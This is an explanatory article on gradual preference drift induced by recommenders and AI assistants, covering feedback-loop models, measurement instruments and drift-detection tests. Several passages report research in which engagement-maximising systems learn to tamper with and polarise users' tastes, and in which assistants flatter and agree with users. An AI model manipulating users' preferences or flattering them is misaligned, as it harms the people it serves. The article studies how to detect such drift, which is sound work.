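# Detecting gradual preference drift caused by recommenders and AI assistants

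## What preference drift is and how repeated exposure produces it

Preference drift is a change in a person's tastes or values that builds up from many small steps in a consistent direction. The idea comes up most often in research on recommender systems, which choose the next video on YouTube, the next song on a streaming service or the order of posts in a social media feed. It applies equally to AI assistants, which many people now consult daily for months. Both kinds of system adapt to what a user seems to like and supply a large share of what that user reads, watches and hears. Since people's likes depend partly on what they have met before, these systems also influence the preferences they adapt to.

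Preference drift can happen over months, in steps too small for anyone to notice. During that time the user is also learning, ageing, making friends and changing jobs, so their tastes would change somewhat even if they stopped using recommenders and AI assistants. Even when a change is detected, it is therefore hard to tell how much of it the system caused.

### Preferences, policies and baselines

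A preference, or taste, is a person's disposition to favour some options over others. Nobody can observe it directly, so it has to be inferred from clicks, ratings and purchases, which are sometimes poor evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because politics interests her, and Bob clicks because his friends appear in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice would be more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics because their tastes differ.

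A value is a broad, slow-changing preference about what matters, such as security or achievement. Values can also shift briefly and then return. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who discussed dilemmas with a language model put personal interests further ahead of social ones, then mostly moved back by the next measurement. A comparison group, who read instead, shifted slowly in the same direction throughout, and by the end the groups hardly differed. A temporary shift like the first group's is a real influence, but it isn't drift because it doesn't accumulate.

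An exposure is one item, answer or conversation that the system puts before the user. A policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which the system chooses what to show or say, such as showing whatever the user is most likely to click or picking at random. The user's taste at time $t$ under policy $\pi$ is written $u_t(\pi)$. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) treat $u_t$ as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content. Multiplying each of the user's entries by the item's matching entry and adding up the results gives the item's value to that user. A single number between 0 and 1 is enough for worked examples.

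Induced drift is the part of the change that would not have happened under a stated alternative, the baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\text{induced drift at time } t = u_t(\pi) - u_t(\pi_0)$$

Both terms describe the same person from the same starting point $u_0$, so the total change splits in two:

$$u_t(\pi) - u_0 = [u_t(\pi) - u_t(\pi_0)] + [u_t(\pi_0) - u_0]$$

If the baseline is "no system", the second bracket is natural drift, the change that would have happened anyway. With any other baseline, it also includes the baseline policy's effect on the user. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper uses random recommendations as its baseline to approximate having no recommender. The approximation is loose because exposure to random items can also change a user's taste.

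Detecting drift, attributing it and evaluating it require different evidence. Detection means establishing whether a user's taste has moved, as measured by $u_t(\pi) - u_0$. Attribution means establishing whether the system moved it, which requires $u_t(\pi_0)$, the user's taste on a path they never took. Evaluation means judging whether the move was bad, which measurement alone cannot settle. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Beforehand he would want never to see conspiracy content, and afterwards he would always want to see it. No policy suits him in both states, and the equations do not determine which state should have authority. The same equations can also describe a change that most people would welcome.

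### The feedback loop

Drift of the induced kind comes from a loop with four stages:

1. From past behaviour, the system infers a taste.
2. It shows items that match the inference.
3. Having seen those items, the user shifts slightly towards them.
4. The user's next choices reflect the shifted taste, and the system infers again.

Facebook explained this process in plain language in 2021, using coloured items as an example. The system begins with a varied selection. The user picks some colours more than others, and the next selection contains only green and blue. The user then picks blue more often, and soon the system offers only blue.

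Both the user's taste and the system's estimate of it can change as the loop repeats. Early on, the estimate can change a lot while the taste stays the same, because the system is still learning about the user. A feed can therefore narrow even if the user's taste hasn't changed. Whether taste also changes depends on the third stage, where the models differ.

### Three rules for the shift

The simplest rule comes from the mere exposure effect, the finding that people tend to like things more as they become familiar. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn it into an update rule. If the system shows an item with features $v_t$, then

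$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \gamma\,(v_t - u_t)$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the gap that one exposure closes.

If a user's taste for some kind of content is 0.30, a system keeps showing items at 0.90, and $\gamma = 0.002$, the gap is 0.60 and the first exposure moves taste by $0.002 \times 0.60 = 0.0012$. Each later step is smaller because the gap has shrunk. After $n$ exposures, the remaining gap is $0.60 \times 0.998^n$. After 300 exposures, the gap is 0.33 and taste is about 0.57. At ten exposures a day, the user's taste moves nearly half the distance to 0.90 in a month, although no single exposure moves it by more than 0.0012.

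The rate in this example is only illustrative, and laboratory effects can be much larger. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, people saw repeated images of invented products in various proportions, and each extra exposure raised the attractiveness of a shape by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain dropped to 0.03 points. These stimuli were new and rather meaningless, so multiplying the gain per exposure over a year of scrolling would not give a reliable estimate of drift.

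Hedonic adaptation pulls the other way. It is the tendency of enjoyment to return to a usual level after a change. With $b$ for the user's fixed baseline and $\kappa$ for the speed of return, the rule is

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \kappa\,(b - u_t)$$

The evidence that repeated exposure can reduce enjoyment comes from short experiments. In one, people's happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100 after three 15-second viewings. Treating that drop in enjoyment as a change in preference is an assumption, because a person can tire of one painting and still like paintings in general.

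When both rules operate, taste settles between the baseline and the content. If adaptation in the worked example is as strong as exposure ($\kappa = 0.002$) and the baseline is the user's starting taste, 0.30, taste moves toward 0.60 instead of 0.90. The table compares this case with the original and with a case without adaptation in which the policy shows random items that average 0.50.

| Exposures | Items at 0.90 | Items at 0.90, with adaptation | Random items averaging 0.50 |
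|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.301 | 0.301 | 0.300 |
| 100 | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| 300 | 0.571 | 0.510 | 0.390 |
| 1,000 | 0.819 | 0.595 | 0.473 |

Without adaptation, induced drift after 300 exposures is $0.571 - 0.390 = 0.18$ against the random baseline. It is 0.27 against a baseline of no exposures, under which this user would have stayed at 0.30. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations, so a figure for induced drift means little without its baseline. When the exposures stop, taste stays where the last item left it under mere exposure alone, but slowly returns to its starting point under adaptation.

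A third rule lets the direction of the shift depend on the user. Biased assimilation is the tendency to move towards content one already agrees with and away from content one dislikes. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent user and item as arrows of length 1. The alignment between them, $c = u \cdot v$, runs from $-1$ (complete dislike) to $1$ (complete liking). Each exposure adds to the taste a piece of the item in proportion to the alignment:

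$$u_{t+1} \propto u_t + \eta\,(u_t \cdot v_t)\,v_t$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the result is scaled back to length 1, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the system repeats one item, the alignment follows an exact formula:

$$\frac{1}{c_t^2} - 1 = (1+\eta)^{-2t}\left(\frac{1}{c_0^2} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so $c_t$ approaches 1 or $-1$ and keeps its initial sign. With $\eta = 0.01$, two users who are nearly indifferent to an item, starting at $0.10$ and $-0.10$, reach $0.89$ and $-0.89$ after 300 showings, and no single step exceeds 0.004. Mere exposure would draw both users towards the item, so observing people who start with a mild dislike can help distinguish the two rules.

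### When the loop settles and when it runs away

Taste cannot grow without limit under any of these three rules. Curmei and colleagues prove that, whatever the sequence of recommendations, it stays bounded under mere exposure, hedonic adaptation and a further rule in which surprise drives the change. They prove the same for mixtures of those rules whose rates sum to at most 1. Under biased assimilation, taste is bounded by definition, because the arrow that represents it always has length 1. In other models taste does grow without limit, and the best known of these comes from Facebook.

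*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) studies matrix factorisation, a common method that gives each user and each item a short vector and scores the match between them. An S-shaped function turns the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The key assumption is that users like positively scored items slightly more than the system predicts, and negatively scored items slightly less. This difference is largest at middling scores and fades at extreme ones, where the user's opinion is already firm.

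This process never settles. An item with a score of 0.5 has a predicted probability of 62%, but for a user at the lowest sensitivity in the paper's simulations, the true probability is 69%. The system observes more likes than it predicted and raises the score, the user again likes the item more often than predicted, and the cycle repeats. At a score of 2 the gap is down to about 0.2 percentage points, but it is still positive. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, provided the items vary along every feature, the process can settle only at a user vector of zeros, which describes a user with no preferences. From any other starting point, each expected update lengthens the vector. They call the result preference amplification. In simulations that started from real film and music ratings, the probability of liking each item moved towards either 1 or 0.

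The proof shows that the system's estimate of the user grows, and the model assumes that true liking is tied to that estimate. Curmei and colleagues object to this assumption because an estimate inside a computer may not be what causes a person's taste to change. Facebook ran an experiment on live users for whom borderline nudity had made up more than a quarter of their videos over a week, and cut the scores of such videos to a tenth of their value. The treated and control groups each had 37,000 users. Over three weeks, the treated users saw progressively less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. Evidently the system had been showing them more of it than suited them. But the experiment did not measure whether their taste for it had ever grown, so it does not answer the objection.

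Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate the user's part in runaway interest from the system's. In their model, clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it, and ignoring it when it is shown lowers that interest. Suppose the system keeps showing the item forever. If interest always has a chance of rising further when it is above some level, and of falling further when it is below that level, it will eventually move arbitrarily far from where it began. If changes in interest are also limited in size, and the average outward push at high and low levels never drops below some minimum, interest goes to one extreme and does not return.

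These conditions concern only the user, so the recommender can only affect how fast preferences run away. In simulations, runaway was fastest when the system knew which items reinforced themselves most strongly and always showed those. It was slower with learning algorithms that try uncertain items, and slowest with random recommendation, though even that produced some runaway. Trying uncertain items does not reliably prevent runaway, because it can help a system discover the most self-reinforcing items. Capping how often any one item appears can prevent it, but the cap is sustainable only if the stock of items grows at least in proportion to time.

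Curmei and colleagues point out that unlimited growth in a person's interest is implausible, and audits of real platforms have not found extremism as strong as models with such growth imply. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reports considerable empirical support for the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion, in which people stay attached to their initial views. This attachment works much like the adaptation baseline described above. Runaway results are best read as showing which way the feedback loop pushes preferences before something else stops it.

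Feedback between recommendations and taste can change a user's preferences a lot, even if it eventually settles. When Curmei and colleagues model the mere-exposure effect with a recommender that always shows its top pick, the user's taste converges on a single repeated item. When items are chosen at random, taste stays near the middle of the catalogue. If the system favours high-scoring items but leaves some room for chance, taste wanders across the range of content while the user's ratings stay fairly constant, because taste and recommendations follow each other. A company that tracked only satisfaction scores would miss this drift.

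Dean and Morgenstern point out that recommendations can make tastes less diverse across a population. If each user repeatedly receives the nearest available item, and there are fewer items than users, groups of users with differing tastes converge on the same few points. They call this mode collapse, and it can occur without anyone becoming extreme. Their remedy is a random mixture of items, weighted so that its dominant direction matches the user's initial taste. This keeps taste close to where it began if the catalogue is rich enough and users become less impressionable over time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating 100 users over 30 steps. In the simulation, the feedback loop magnifies small initial differences of opinion. Occasionally showing users content from elsewhere in the range stops the steady drift to the extremes, but reduces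 engagement somewhat.

### Drift without intent

A recommender can change users' tastes without being designed to. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a standard learning algorithm built on the assumption that tastes are fixed. Its simulated users drift towards whatever it recommends, but the algorithm doesn't model this drift. The more heavily it relies on its existing estimates of users' tastes, the more it can polarise them. Dean and Morgenstern's model suggests that drift may go unnoticed because, from the ratings alone, it looks like good prediction. In their model, a system can earn close to the best possible ratings by repeatedly recommending any item the user mildly likes, because the user's taste moves towards that item.

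A recommender's accuracy can thus improve either because the system gets better at predicting its users or because its users become easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses this observation to define when a system has an incentive to change people. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed if the learning algorithm would pick up that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the system behaves that way. For a next-click recommender, the incentive to make users more predictable is usually present but hidden, because training never links a recommendation to its later effect on how predictable the user is.

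A small change to how a recommender is trained can increase preference drift, even when its target stays the same. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender trained only to predict clicks, in a world where each article shown raised interest in its topic. They then added an outer layer of training, still aimed at click accuracy, which ran 20 copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Accuracy rose faster, and users' interests moved sooner and further. At equal accuracy, the extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that a system must be fairly accurate before it can benefit from changing its users. Because drift was built into the simulation, the results show how training methods affect it, but not how far real readers' interests would move. The simulation also separates two effects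 that look alike in aggregate data, because the recommender could either change what individuals liked or drive away those who were hard to predict.

Training a recommender to maximise long-run engagement creates a clear incentive to change users' preferences. Such systems usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to maximise total future rewards, here clicks or time spent. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for changing the user as part of a policy for maximising that total. Their simulated recommender of political content consistently learned to polarise users with its early choices so that similar recommendations would succeed more often later. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulations had similar results. A system that optimised for long-term engagement strongly concentrated users' tastes, and one that optimised for the next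 click did so to a lesser degree.

Changing a user's preferences can be worth an early loss in reward if it leads to larger gains later. In the conspiracy example above, the system loses 100 points on the first push because the user dislikes it, then gains 100 on each later push because he now approves. Over $H$ steps the total is $100(H-2)$, so pushing is worthwhile whenever the horizon is longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for users who have two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average reward after the switch is higher than the best average available without it, the switch is always optimal over a long enough horizon.

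Shortening the horizon over which a system optimizes does not solve the problem. Clickbait wins the next click but erodes the user's trust, so a system that optimizes only the next step has an incentive to use it, while a longer horizon may remove that incentive. According to the same paper, this was part of why YouTube explored longer horizons. Krueger and colleagues add that a system with no incentive to change people's tastes does not necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. They think having neither incentive is often better, since a system designed to preserve tastes would also resist changes that come from good arguments.

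Long-run objectives are in commercial use. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, rewards recommendations that lead to deeper sessions and to uses beyond a person's established interests. The method improved measures of engagement and retention in Pinterest's tests and now runs on several parts of the site. Those measures cannot show whether anyone's taste changed, but the incentive argument applies to targets like these.

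For AI assistants, the pressure may come mainly from favouring short-term results. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, argues that training favours whichever reply feels most supportive in the moment, often one that agrees with the user and accepts their framing. Retention goals and usage-based pricing add to this pressure, and few developers measure longer-term outcomes. In the loop, such an assistant infers a user's leaning, gives a reply that fits it, and then receives the same leaning, perhaps slightly stronger, in the next message.

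## Measuring a person's tastes over months

To find out whether a user's taste has changed, a researcher needs at least two measurements, months apart, that would give the same result if the taste had stayed the same. The clicks that platforms routinely record don't meet this requirement because they depend on what the system offers as well as on what the user likes. Someone whose feed is mostly politics will click mostly on politics, even if they are only mildly interested in it.

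### Clicks, tastes and slates

A choice model separates the two influences. It is an equation that gives the probability of each choice from the user's taste and the available options. In their 2022 simulations, Carroll and colleagues used a form of the conditional logit, a common model of choice. It starts from the slate, the set of items that the system shows at one time. The probability that the user picks an item of kind $x$ is

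$$P(x) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta\, u \cdot x}$$

Here $s(x)$ is that kind's share of the slate, $u \cdot x$ is its value to the user, and $\beta$ measures how consistently the user picks what they value. The sign $\propto$ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. When $\beta = 0$, the user clicks each kind in proportion to its share of the slate, and when $\beta$ is very large, they almost always pick a favourite.

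Suppose a slate contains only politics and sport, and a user values politics at 0.60 and sport at 0.40, with $\beta = 2$. If the slate is half politics, the two weights are $0.5 \times e^{1.2} = 1.66$ and $0.5 \times e^{0.8} = 1.11$, so 60% of clicks go to politics. If the system then raises politics to 80% of the slate, the weights become 2.66 and 0.45, and politics gets 86% of clicks even though the user's taste hasn't changed. The table adds two more cases, with the value of sport fixed at 0.40.

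| Case | Value of politics | Politics' share of slate | $\beta$ | Clicks on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 50% | 2 | 60% |
| Only the slate changes | 0.60 | 80% | 2 | 86% |
| Taste rises, slate share falls | 0.80 | 40% | 2 | 60% |
| Only consistency changes | 0.60 | 50% | 4 | 69% |

In the third row, the user's taste for politics has grown by a third, but the click rate hasn't changed. Someone who measures drift by clicks can therefore miss real drift, as well as infer drift that never happened.

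An analyst with a record of every slate can correct for what was offered. The analyst divides the odds of a click on politics by the odds of politics in the slate, then takes the natural logarithm. The result is $\beta$ times the difference between the two tastes. It is 0.40 for both of the first two rows, which correctly indicates no change. This calculation is impossible if the log contains clicks but not slates.

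### When the choice model is wrong

The correction recovers the taste gap only if the analyst knows $\beta$. In the last row of the table, the user has become more consistent, perhaps by paying closer attention or learning to judge items by their thumbnails. An analyst who still assumes $\beta = 2$ will conclude that the gap between politics and sport has doubled, from 0.20 to 0.40. Consistency can also change along with taste. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, $\beta$ peaked at 1 for one region of taste and at 4 for another, so users who drifted between them also became more or less predictable.

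Choices also depend on things that a simple choice model leaves out, such as the position and length of a reply. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four unlabelled language models side by side, in shuffled positions. If position had no effect, each panel would have received 25% of first places, but the last panel got 28.6%. Length had a bigger effect. Each additional 100 characters in a model's first reply multiplied that model's odds of being chosen by 1.57. If an assistant's replies grow longer over a year, some of the resulting change in choices will look like a change in taste unless the choice model includes a term for length. Carroll and colleagues' model assumes that the user always picks something. They call this unrealistic and suggest adding a "none of these" option to every slate.

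Analysts can hardly measure changing tastes without assuming a choice model, which describes how people choose given their tastes. Carroll and colleagues considered using people's choices to learn both the choice model and how tastes change. But the standard algorithm for such problems assumes that the hidden state, here a person's tastes, changes linearly and that the analyst knows how many dimensions it has. Neither assumption is likely to hold for real users. The researchers therefore assume a choice model and check it by predicting choices in histories held out from fitting. In their simulations, a more accurate choice model predicted these choices better. This is useful because analysts can observe real people's choices but not their tastes.

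A model can predict clicks well and still estimate a person's tastes incorrectly. In the example above, a taste gap of 0.20 with $\beta = 4$ and a gap of 0.40 with $\beta = 2$ produce the same click rates on every slate. More clicks of the same kind can't distinguish them, so a claim about drift also needs other evidence.

### Four instruments

A platform can occasionally replace its personalised slate with a random one, drawn from the same mix of content each time. Changes in clicks on these random slates then can't be caused by changes in what the platform offers. Carroll and colleagues' simulated data included many such slates, and others that concentrated on one randomly chosen kind of content. They trained a model on 10,000 histories of ten choices each, and it estimated tastes nearly as well as a calculation that used the simulation's true rules for how tastes change.

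The main weakness of random slates is that they yield little data per person. If the user's taste for politics rises from 0.60 to 0.80 in the example, clicks on an evenly divided slate rise from 60% to 69%. With 100 choices at each date, the standard error of the difference is nearly 7 points, so a 9-point rise could easily be chance. With 500 choices at each date, it is 3 points. A user who makes 50 choices a day, one of them from a random slate, would need more than three months to supply the first 100 random-slate choices. Pooling users gives precise averages sooner, but an average can stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. Random slates also leave the problem of $\beta$ unsolved. In models such as Dean and Morgenstern's, showing an item to observe a taste also changes that taste.

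Researchers can ask people about their tastes directly in repeated surveys. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews established questionnaires that could track chatbots' effects over time, including scales for basic values. One such scale, the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire, contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each of 19 values. Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 to 6.

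Asking the same questions again allows people to repeat remembered answers, but changing the questions can be worse. *Deflecting the Value Compass* divided the 57 descriptions into three forms of 19, so that nobody saw the same one twice. The forms agreed well in a preliminary study of 100 people, with an average correlation of 0.79, but average scores for some groups of values differed between forms by up to 0.37 points, about as much as the effect that the main experiment later found. The experimenters therefore varied the order of the forms across participants and adjusted for the form in their analysis. A researcher who used one form in January and another in June without these precautions could mistake the difference between forms for drift. Over several months, people have time to forget their exact answers, so repeating the same items is usually safer.

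Surveys have other drawbacks. People drop out of long studies, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people may talk to a chatbot differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations. Just asking people to reflect on their values can also shift the priorities they report.

Choices made outside the platform, such as library loans, magazine subscriptions or donations, are useful because the system doesn't select the options. But shops and libraries present their own selections, often arranged by other recommenders, and a person may make only a few relevant choices in a year. Prices and income also affect those choices. These records are therefore better for checking a result from another instrument than for tracking one person month by month.

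Different measures of the same preference often disagree, even when researchers take them in one sitting. Kirk and colleagues compared people's ratings and rankings of the four models with the amounts they said they would pay for them, and with behaviour such as which model they spoke to first and how much they wrote to it. Ratings and stated payments identified the same favourite 72% of the time. Stated preferences and behaviour agreed only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher who began with ratings and later switched to behaviour would therefore see many apparent changes in preference even if people's tastes had stayed the same.

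The fourth instrument is the text of a user's messages to an assistant, from which a language model can estimate the user's values without a questionnaire. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a starting point, but warn that without proper validation such scores are only weak, context-dependent approximations. A person who never mentions tradition may still care about it. Someone who asks about a new job in March and a sick parent in June will sound more ambitious in March, even if their values have not changed.

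Users also pick up an assistant's language in their messages to it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, participants wrote advice after talking to a model. The overlap in content words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher between their advice and their own conversation than between their advice and another person's conversation with the same model about the same problem. This borrowing could change a text-based score even if the person's values haven't changed. Kirk and colleagues found a similar effect on tone. When a model flattered or agreed more in one turn, the user tended to do the same in the next, and the reverse was also true. Updates to the scoring model can also create false drift, so the analyst should score old and new messages with the same version.

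Using a language model in place of the user doesn't solve these problems. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and conversation transcripts, and asked it to rank the four models as that person would. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time. People's own ratings and rankings, given in the same session, agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. People's answers are therefore noisy too, since nearly a third of favourites changed with the form of the question even though no time had passed.

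### Why people cannot report their own drift

People tend to reconstruct their memory of earlier tastes from what they think now, so they may answer inaccurately when asked whether their tastes have changed. This limits the usefulness of asking them directly, even though it seems simpler than the other methods.

*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) describes a classic 1973 experiment by Goethals and Reckman. High-school students reported their attitudes to bussing pupils between schools to achieve racial integration. They then discussed the issue in small groups with students who shared their view and one person working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the opposite side. The students moved towards that person's position. When they tried to recall their original attitudes, their answers were closer to their new attitudes than to the ones they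 had first reported.

Some people remember their past attitudes worse than others, which makes the error more serious. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discuss an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them typically changed their minds, and when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new attitude. A control group recalled its earlier attitudes accurately. Recall therefore failed in the people who had changed, who are the ones a study of drift needs to find.

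The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people recall a past attitude by starting from their current one and asking whether that sort of attitude changes. If they assume that it is stable, they conclude that they must always have felt this way.

Wolfe and Williams found the same bias over a longer interval. Students reported whether they believed that spanking was an effective way to discipline children. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided article on the subject, reported their current belief and tried to recall their original one. Their recollections leaned towards what they now believed. Students who had read an article against their view recalled their original belief less accurately. How much their beliefs had changed accounted for this difference, but how well they had understood the article did not.

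In each of these experiments, participants could have identified a single discussion, essay or article as a reason for changing their minds. Someone whose taste changes through thousands of small exposures has no such event to remember, so their recall is unlikely to be better.

Keeping the original answers removes the need to rely on memory, but the person's own scale can still move, a problem called response shift. Suppose someone rates their interest in politics as 5 out of 7 in January. By December they follow every debate, but they have also met people who spend hours a day on politics, so they give themselves a 5 again. Their interest has grown, but the ratings don't show it because their standard for a 5 has risen too.

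*Deflecting the Value Compass* shows how hard it is to interpret a general shift in ratings. After the conversations with language models, average ratings across all the values rose by 0.07 to 0.26 points. The analysis subtracts each person's average rating to measure which values matter more than others. After this adjustment, concern for other people and for nature appeared to fall, although their raw ratings had barely moved. The ratings can't show whether everything briefly mattered more to people or they had just begun to use higher numbers.

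One remedy for response shift is to ask people to rate their earlier selves by today's standards. This puts both ratings on one scale, but it relies on people remembering their earlier tastes accurately. A better check is to have them also rate a fixed example, such as a description of someone who reads two political articles a week. If a respondent rates the same description differently months later, their standards have probably changed. Asking people to choose between two concrete items avoids the rating scale.

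### A two-year test of stated preferences

PRISM-X is one of the few studies to ask the same people about their AI preferences again after years of use. In 2023, participants wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted AI models to behave. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed 530 of them their old statements and asked whether these still reflected their preferences, and 92% said they did. The proportion using language models every day had risen from 5% to 32% in the meantime, so the result looks like evidence that these preferences are very stable.

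PRISM-X participants' agreement with statements they had written two years earlier is weaker evidence of stable views than it looks, because they saw their old answers before giving new ones. In early results from Wolfe and Williams (2020), some people saw the opposite of their original belief about gun control, presented as their own, and 80% of them accepted it. PRISM-X showed people their real statements, but if people will often accept even a reversed belief as their own, agreeing with a real one doesn't show that they would have written it again.

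The statements were also broad enough that someone could change their mind about details and still agree with them. When given the chance, 47% of participants edited theirs, usually only slightly. Requests for personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50% of participants, and no other theme became significantly more common. Having participants start from their old text probably made the changes look smaller, because anyone who left it alone counted as unchanged.

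Kirk and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether they could still use the old statements to personalise a model, and 92% agreement is a reasonable basis for doing so. A study measuring drift would need participants to write a new statement before seeing the old one. Judges who did not know which statement was newer could then compare the two.

### Passing and lasting shifts

Even a good instrument can give misleading results if researchers use it at the wrong time. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measured 200 American adults three times in one session. Each time, they read about a real person's dilemma, wrote advice and filled in one of the value forms. Before the second piece of advice, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written text. The models had instructions to help with the reasoning without recommending anything.

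The outcome was how much weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as security and care for others. Right after the conversation, this weight had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the reading group, depending on the model. That is 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a sizeable effect for a ten-minute conversation. After the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.08 points and was not statistically detectable for any of the three models.

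The difference closed because scores in the conversation groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points and scores in the reading group rose by another 0.11. The third part of the session took only about six minutes, so even a short delay changed the result.

If researchers had surveyed these people on a day when they hadn't used an assistant, and again six months later just after a conversation, they could have found a shift of 0.3 or 0.4 points without any lasting change in values. Drift, by contrast, would remain after a break from the assistant.

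The right length for the break is uncertain. The same paper cites a 30-minute exercise on values whose effects were still measurable four weeks later, and a study in which five-minute chats with a deliberately persuasive chatbot shifted moral judgements for two weeks. A survey taken a week after use could therefore still reflect the effects of a single conversation. Measuring twice, for example one day and one month after use, would show whether a shift is fading.

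Another effect appeared only later in the experiment. By the last measurement, people's value scores varied less within the conversation groups than in the reading group, and the difference was statistically clear for ChatGPT and Gemini. People differed less in how pronounced their priorities were, but the study found no sign that they ranked their values more alike. A researcher who tracked only the average would have missed this. How much participants liked or trusted a model did not reliably predict how far their values moved.

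### What a usable measure needs

Any drift alarm relies on a series of scores, so errors in the scores make it less reliable. First, each measurement should use the same questions or the same mix of options, scored the same way. Participants should answer before they see any earlier answers. Asking them to rate the same few examples each time would help show whether they have started using the rating scale differently.

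Each measurement also has to come a fixed time after the person last used the system. Ideally, the first comes before they start using it, because a baseline taken after a year of use already includes that year's drift.

The measure must also be independent of the system. A recommender's internal estimate of a user's taste is unsuitable because it can change when the taste hasn't, for instance when the company retrains the model. An assistant whose influence is under study shouldn't ask the questions or interpret the answers. Researchers can instead use a separate survey or have the person choose among items that the system did not select.

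The delay is the hardest requirement to meet. People who use an assistant every day have to stop for days or weeks before each measurement, and those willing to stop may be the ones who depend on it least.

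## Why slow drift passes threshold alarms, and which tests catch it

Suppose a researcher uses a measure that meets these requirements to score one person's taste for political content every week. While the taste stays the same, the scores vary around it with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. This SD is the noise in one person's scores, not the differences between people. Now suppose that, starting in January, the taste rises by 0.02 SD a week, or about 1 SD over a year. By December the person's average score is higher than about 85% of the scores they would have had in January, yet each weekly change is only a fiftieth of the noise. People rarely notice such a change in themselves, so finding it depends on the test.

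### Rolling and fixed references

A threshold alarm signals when a measured change exceeds a set size. An alarm that compares each score with last week's can barely detect slow drift, because the average weekly change is only 0.02 SD, while the difference between two noisy scores has an SD of 1.41. With a limit at three times that, 4.24, the alarm goes off by chance about once in 370 weeks. Drift barely changes that rate, even after ten years, when the taste would have moved by 10 SD.

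Comparing each score with the average of the previous 12 weeks removes most of the noise from the reference, but this rolling reference drifts along with the user because the researcher recomputes it from recent data. The middle of the 12-week window is 6.5 weeks back, so the average gap between a score and the reference is $6.5 \times 0.02 = 0.13$ SD, however much the user's taste has changed overall. A longer window increases the gap only slowly, and an average gap of 1 SD would take a window of 99 weeks.

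If the researcher measures a reference once at the start and keeps it fixed, the gap between it and later measurements can grow as preferences drift. The table gives the average gap for each kind of comparison, in standard deviations, with the first 12 weeks as the fixed reference.

| Week | Against last week | Against the previous 12 weeks | Against the first 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
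| 26 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 52 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 104 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 1.95 |

Rolling references are popular because they adjust to slow seasonal changes that would set off an alarm with a fixed reference. They also detect sudden changes well, because a jump of 3 SD stands out against the previous 12 weeks.

The Page–Hinkley test falls between the two. *Detecting Domain Shifts in Myoelectric Activations* (2025) describes it as adding up the differences between each value and the running average of the values so far. In the example, that average climbs half as fast as the taste, so the gap grows, but only to about 0.5 SD after a year.

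Lowering the limit on a threshold alarm doesn't solve the problem, because noise then sets it off. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated prediction models that could be retrained only a few times. One policy retrained a model whenever its recent error rate rose more than about 13% above its normal level, and noise triggered most of the allowed retrainings before any drift had begun.

A recommender's own prediction errors are a poor signal of drift for a similar reason. If the recommender relearns the user's taste every week, it keeps predicting well as the taste changes. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a classifier made of many decision trees, which keeps learning and replaces trees that become unreliable. A separate alarm added up the classifier's errors. When a sudden change raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, an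 alarm with a high threshold detected it in none of 100 runs. With tree replacement switched off, the alarm detected the change in 49 runs. Ordinary learning in the existing trees had removed 98.6% of the extra error before the alarm could add it up.

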